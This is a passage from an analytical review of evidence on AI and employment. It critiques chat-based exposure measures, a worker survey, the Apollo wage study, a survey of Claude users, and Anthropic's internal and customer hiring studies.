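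The paper attributes the reversal to the channels having different users, because both channels use the same models and the same method of sorting conversations into tasks. But people also use the two channels differently. Anthropic (2026) reported, for example, that coding has been moving from collaborative chats to more automated API use. A programmer who makes that switch changes the data for both channels while doing the same job. The two regressions also cover somewhat different occupations, since some occupations have enough data in only one channel.

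Observed exposure combines data from the channels, so the Anthropic study did not require a choice between them. But because the channels differ, there is good reason to publish a separate score for each.

### Comparing chat data with a survey of workers

A survey can avoid the problem of platform choice by asking workers about every AI product they use. Bick and colleagues ran such a survey in August and November 2025 and in February and May 2026, with about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each time. Their questions closely follow the CPS, which makes it easier to check the answers against official data. Respondents come from a commercial online panel instead of a random sample, so the researchers weight them to match the CPS on demographics, employment and occupation.

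Respondents type in their job title, and the survey shows them the ten most important O\*NET activities for that occupation, since asking everyone about thousands of possible tasks would take too long. They select the activities they regularly do, 4.7 on average, and then mark those for which they use generative AI. Their answers give an adoption rate for each activity, which is the share of people doing it who use AI for it. Claude data can't provide this rate because they don't cover people who do the same work without Claude.

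By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. More than 80% of occupations had an adoption rate above 20%, but the highest rate for any single activity was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. The rates for individual activities were fairly stable from one wave to the next, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76.

The survey and the chat records of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot all correlate weakly with one another, with every pairwise correlation below 0.4. This supports the objection that one company's data can't represent all AI use, though Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from how the companies sort chats into tasks.

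Their main example is editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this activity in O\*NET. A lawyer who polishes a contract is editing, but O\*NET would list that work under drafting legal documents. Software that sees only the text can't tell that the user is a lawyer, so it tends to pick the generic label. As a result, the ten most common activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey. (These activities are broader than the O\*NET tasks that observed exposure scores.)

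Bick and colleagues conclude that exposure measures based on chat data, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate. Like Yin and Ogut, they describe these measures as shares of AI use by occupation, which isn't how observed exposure works. Their objection still applies, but the threshold changes its effect. If 1,000 conversations that lawyers have about contracts are assigned to a generic editing task that already has 50,000, that task's score hardly changes. But the task of drafting legal documents might be left with 60 observations and score zero. Observed exposure would then be too low for lawyers, and readers couldn't detect the error from the scores.

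Splitting observations between near-identical tasks doesn't fix this misclassification, because tasks like "edit written materials" and "draft legal documents" aren't similar enough to be split. Misclassification also weakens part of Yin and Ogut's argument. If 32% of Claude conversations look like computing work partly because the software tends to choose generic computing tasks, then computing workers make up a smaller share of users than it appears, and dividing by representation corrects for the wrong thing.

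The survey also provides a check on individual scores. The table compares each occupation's observed exposure with the share of its workers who told Bick and colleagues that they use generative AI at work.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Workers who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 26.7% |
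| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Information security analysts | 48.6% | 85.4% |

The two columns measure different things and needn't match, but the gaps for customer service representatives and data entry keyers are large. One explanation is that the survey misses AI that works in place of a person. When a company's chatbot answers a customer, no representative has used AI, so none would report it. If so, the high scores are a useful warning that a survey of workers would miss.

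The other explanation is that a few companies send a lot of customer service and data entry work through the API while most employers have changed very little. That would be enough for the work to pass the threshold and count as almost fully automated. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardized procedures, compliance rules and confidential data may be keeping AI out of many clerical jobs. Neither source can show which explanation is right, because the Claude data don't include the number of employers involved and the survey covers only what workers themselves do with AI.

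A worker's occupation also explains less than 20% of the differences in AI use between workers in the survey. When individual activities are compared, the type of activity explains about 11% of the differences in AI use, and adding which worker is doing it raises that to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their job while colleagues with the same title use none, so a score for each occupation would hide most of the variation even if it used every AI company's data.

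## Evidence from wages, worker surveys and companies

Massenkoff and McCrory studied unemployment and hiring, but AI could also hurt people who keep their jobs. An employer that depends less on a worker's skills can hold down pay without dismissing anyone. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, looked for signs of this for *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They found no detectable effect on employment, but they report that real wages in highly exposed occupations have fallen 6.7% behind since 2023, though that figure is probably too high.

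### The Apollo wage study

Edlich and Slok took average wages and employment in 321 occupations for 2015 to 2025 from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, and adjusted the wages for inflation. They call their exposure measure the Anthropic Economic Index, but the scores are observed exposure. Any bias from Claude's user base therefore carries over into their results.

They count an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5, and only 11 of the 321 do. Eight of those are in the March study's top ten. The other three are medical transcriptionists, database architects and statistical assistants, who together make up just over 0.1% of workers. Customer service representatives make up almost half of the 5.8 million people in the group. But the wage regression gives every occupation equal weight, so statistical assistants affect the result as much as customer service representatives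 do.

The comparison group is also unusual, because only two of the 321 occupations have scores that round to zero, while more than half of those in Anthropic's released data score exactly zero. Edlich and Slok explain that Anthropic leaves out rare occupations to protect privacy, and that no whole sector is missing. It seems more likely that the matching dropped nearly all the occupations that score zero, which were the March study's comparison group. The wage study therefore compares 11 heavily exposed occupations with about 310 that mostly have some exposure.

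### What the 6.7% measures

Edlich and Slok's 6.7% estimate comes from a regression that compares average wage levels in 2023–25 with those in 2015–22. If the estimate is right, wages in the exposed occupations were about 6.5% lower in 2023–25 than they would have been had they kept pace with wages in other occupations. Edlich and Slok describe the 6.7% as a decline in real wage growth, which could wrongly suggest that wages grew 6.7 points more slowly every year.

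The study's own list of wage changes shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, real wages fell by an average of 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% in the rest, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Most of a 6.7% gap would have to have arisen before ChatGPT's release or in 2025. Real wages also rose in four of the 11, including customer service (2.6%) and data entry (3.2%). Those four account for more than 60% of the workers whom Edlich and Slok describe as bearing the wage costs of AI.

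They also repeated the regression with two other cutoffs.

| Cutoff for high exposure | Occupations above it | Change in real wages | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35 | −1.9% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (headline result) | 11 | −6.7% | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.7% (not significant) | 1.4 |

The headline result is more than three times as large as either of these estimates, although Edlich and Slok write that it "sits between these estimates". Moving the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.5 adds only four occupations. To bring the average from −1.7% to −6.7%, wages in those four would have had to fall by about 15% relative to other occupations. Wages in the four fell by 0.2% to 5.4% between 2022 and 2024.

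A likely explanation is that the headline regression used the score itself instead of the cutoff. The 6.7% would then be the predicted difference between an occupation that scores 0 and one that scores 1, though no occupation scores that high. The highly exposed occupations average about 0.63 and the others about 0.15, so the predicted gap between them would be roughly 3%.

The study's separate results for types of work support the same conclusion. They include a wage estimate for blue-collar occupations, none of which has an exposure score above 0.12. A cutoff of 0.5 would leave no exposed blue-collar occupations, so there would be nothing to estimate. The corresponding employment estimate implies that full exposure would multiply blue-collar employment by more than seven, the kind of figure that results from extrapolating a line from 0.12 to 1.

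The study's most alarming number, a 24.3% decline for service workers, has the same weakness. Edlich and Slok's examples of service workers include waiters, childcare workers and police officers, but the only service occupation above the cutoff is medical transcription, where real wages fell by 1.5% between 2022 and 2024. They do advise caution because the sample is small. They also report a 10.7% decline for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and no significant change for the highest-paid quarter, and conclude that AI is hurting those least able to bear it. That conclusion needs a regression that clearly uses one definition of exposure throughout.

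Edlich and Slok estimate that lost income totals $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of the 5.8 million workers. That estimate depends directly on the 6.7% decline. With a 1.9% decline, the total for the same workers would be about $8 billion, so it is hard to accept $28 billion as the "conservative lower-bound estimate" they call it.

The estimated effect on employment is a fall of about 6%, almost the same as for wages, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 21% to a rise of 11%. The finding of "no detectable effect" therefore doesn't rule out a large fall in employment, and the results can't show that firms are cutting pay instead of staff.

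In their payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse, with employers adjusting mainly through employment and hardly at all through pay. Their result covers workers aged 22 to 25, while the Apollo averages include all ages. An occupation's average wage also rises when firms hire fewer beginners, who earn less than their colleagues, even if nobody gets a raise. A slowdown in junior hiring would tend to hide a fall in pay in the Apollo data. For now, there is some evidence that wages in exposed jobs have grown a little more slowly than elsewhere, by perhaps 1% to 3% in total, but little evidence that AI is the reason.

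### Who worries about losing their job

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares observed exposure with what workers expect. It uses open-ended interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with 80,508 Claude users. About a fifth of them voiced concern about economic displacement, either in general or for themselves.

Massenkoff, who led the analysis, had Claude identify respondents who said that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or would probably do so soon. Their share rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of observed exposure. At that rate, the share would be about 10 points higher among computer programmers than in an occupation that scores zero. Respondents in the top quarter of exposure mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the bottom quarter.

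Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to see their own job as threatened. Among respondents who specified who benefited from their productivity gains from AI, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

The respondents were people with personal Claude accounts who chose to take part. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may be more likely than others to think the benefits go to them, and that employees using Claude through a company account might answer differently. The sample probably excludes people who have avoided AI because they fear it.

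The interviewer also didn't ask about most of these things directly. Claude inferred occupations from passing remarks and from answers to the first question, about what the person had last used a chatbot for. A teacher who had just built a website with Claude might be mistaken for a web developer. That would raise her exposure score and, if web developers worry more, increase the error in the comparison. Someone who fears for his job but didn't mention it counts as unworried.

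Claude could infer career stage for only about half of the respondents. It put people who mentioned homework in the early-career group, and people who ran a business or hired others in the senior group. This sorting may explain part of the difference in worry between the groups, because people who own a business have no employer who could replace them.

Workers' worry is weak evidence of job loss. Among respondents whose work AI had sped up, those with the largest gains worried most, perhaps because they could see how little time their tasks now took. But people whom AI had slowed down were also unusually worried. Some were artists and writers who found AI of little use in their own work but still expected it to make work harder to find. News coverage of programmers' prospects could explain much of the link between worry and exposure even if no programmer had lost a job.

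### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce, which uses AI about as heavily as any. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), Wilmers and colleagues used personnel records, logs of what AI agents did, calendars, Slack messages, hiring managers' scorecards and 17 interviews. An agent here is a version of Claude that carries out a long task, such as writing and testing a program, with only occasional instructions.

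From early 2025 to 2026, the share of junior employees fell from 27% to 9% among new technical hires and from 21% to 14% among all technical staff. By August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

Anthropic has given a smaller share of its new jobs to beginners, but the published shares don't show that it employs fewer of them, because the total has grown quickly. The company tripled in size in a year and was hiring more technical staff than before, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses. If its technical staff had also tripled, say from 100 people to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42. If annual technical hiring had tripled as well, from 100 to 300, the company would have hired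 27 juniors in both years.

There is direct evidence that AI influenced some of these decisions. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Even there, most managers did not say this. One interviewee said that for performance engineers, who make software run faster, the kind of person the team needed had changed almost overnight.

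Co-founder Jack Clark says one reason to prefer experienced people is that their judgment is now worth more. A senior researcher once needed a large team to run experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work, which makes knowing which experiments to run more valuable. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Hiring managers' scorecards fit this account, since they increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical knowledge. But a company that has become famous and rich can also attract senior people who would have turned it down two years earlier, and that would lower the junior share even if AI had no effect.

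Productivity rose sharply by the study's measures, with each engineer submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. To separate AI's contribution from other causes, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters went on to add much more code, and their coworkers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But the researchers acknowledge that the engineers chose when to adopt. Someone about to start a large new project has more reason to try an agent, and would have written more code anyway.

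The six-to-one ratio does not mean that the agents do six times as much work as the staff, because one person can run several agents at once and an agent's hour may achieve much less than a person's. In a typical interactive session, the agent spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Employees now spend 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%, and even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. As long as people have to direct and check the agents, more agent hours can increase the need for experienced staff.

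Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's framing and Anthropic's motives, shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to publicize large productivity gains from its own product.

Even if every figure is right, few employers resemble Anthropic. Its staff get new models early and know how they work, and a large part of its business is writing software, which people use Claude for most. Anthropic's experience also can't explain the March result, because its junior job postings fell most steeply after December 2025, but hiring of young people into exposed occupations had already weakened nationally in 2024, before Claude Code existed.

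### Interviews at 58 companies

Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including start-ups built around AI, manufacturers more than a century old, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose the companies for variety and do not present them as representative.

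Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described eliminating a position and dismissing the person in it. According to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), most of the others expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from leaving jobs unfilled after people resigned.

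One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it set up an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it did not need junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with Claude's help. Neely notes that junior analysts learn what to question by writing such queries and defending the results. Some firms are looking for new ways to teach those skills. One law firm, for example, now has junior and senior lawyers review AI-written drafts together.

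Nine companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Contractors abroad were among the first to lose work, and the US household survey would not record those losses.

Companies described increased output as a benefit of AI more often than saving labor. Of the uses of AI with a stated benefit, 55% increased output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees. An executive at one company found that employees were hiding that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. If that is common, employers may not yet know how far they could reduce their staff.

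### Whether slower hiring can explain flat unemployment

The interviews fit the explanation that firms can stop hiring without laying anyone off, which leaves unemployment flat at first. When a company grows without hiring, its employment doesn't fall either, and the loss is the jobs it would otherwise have added.

But slower hiring should raise unemployment eventually, because experienced people who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons take longer to find new ones. How much it rises depends on how far hiring falls and on whether dismissals fall too. The invented figures below show where unemployment among exposed workers would settle under different monthly rates of hiring and dismissal.

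| Workers who become unemployed each month | Unemployed people who find a job each month | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 32.3% | 3.0% |
| 1.0% | 27.8% (14% lower) | 3.5% |
| 0.9% | 27.8% (14% lower) | 3.1% |
| 1.0% | 24.2% (25% lower) | 4.0% |

In this example, unemployed people's chances of finding work would have to fall by a quarter to raise unemployment by one percentage point, about the smallest rise the March test can detect. A 14% fall, the size of the decline Massenkoff and McCrory found among young workers, would add only half a point even if it applied to every age group, and they found no such decline among older workers. If employers also dismissed slightly fewer people, the rise would almost disappear. Flat unemployment is therefore compatible with weaker entry-level hiring, even if AI caused all of the hiring decline.

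The interviews can't settle whether AI caused companies to hire fewer people. The two-thirds figure doesn't show how many jobs are involved, since a company that canceled one vacancy counts the same as one that canceled a hundred. Executives are also guessing how many people they would have hired without AI, and some may be using AI as an excuse, as with layoffs. One start-up said it would need four times its current staff without AI, which nobody can check.

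Anthropic's customers are also a poor guide to what other employers are doing. Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census". The customers chose to pay for Claude, presumably because they had work it could do, and companies that tried it and gave up are unlikely to be in the sample. Restaurants and construction firms, which are large employers, have much less of that work. Interviewees may also want to please Anthropic or justify the money spent.

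Even an accurate account of these 58 companies would not show the effect on the whole labor market. A firm that grows without hiring may be taking business from competitors, who then need fewer staff whether or not they use AI themselves. It may also lower its prices, leaving customers with more money to spend elsewhere, which could create jobs at companies that never bought Claude.
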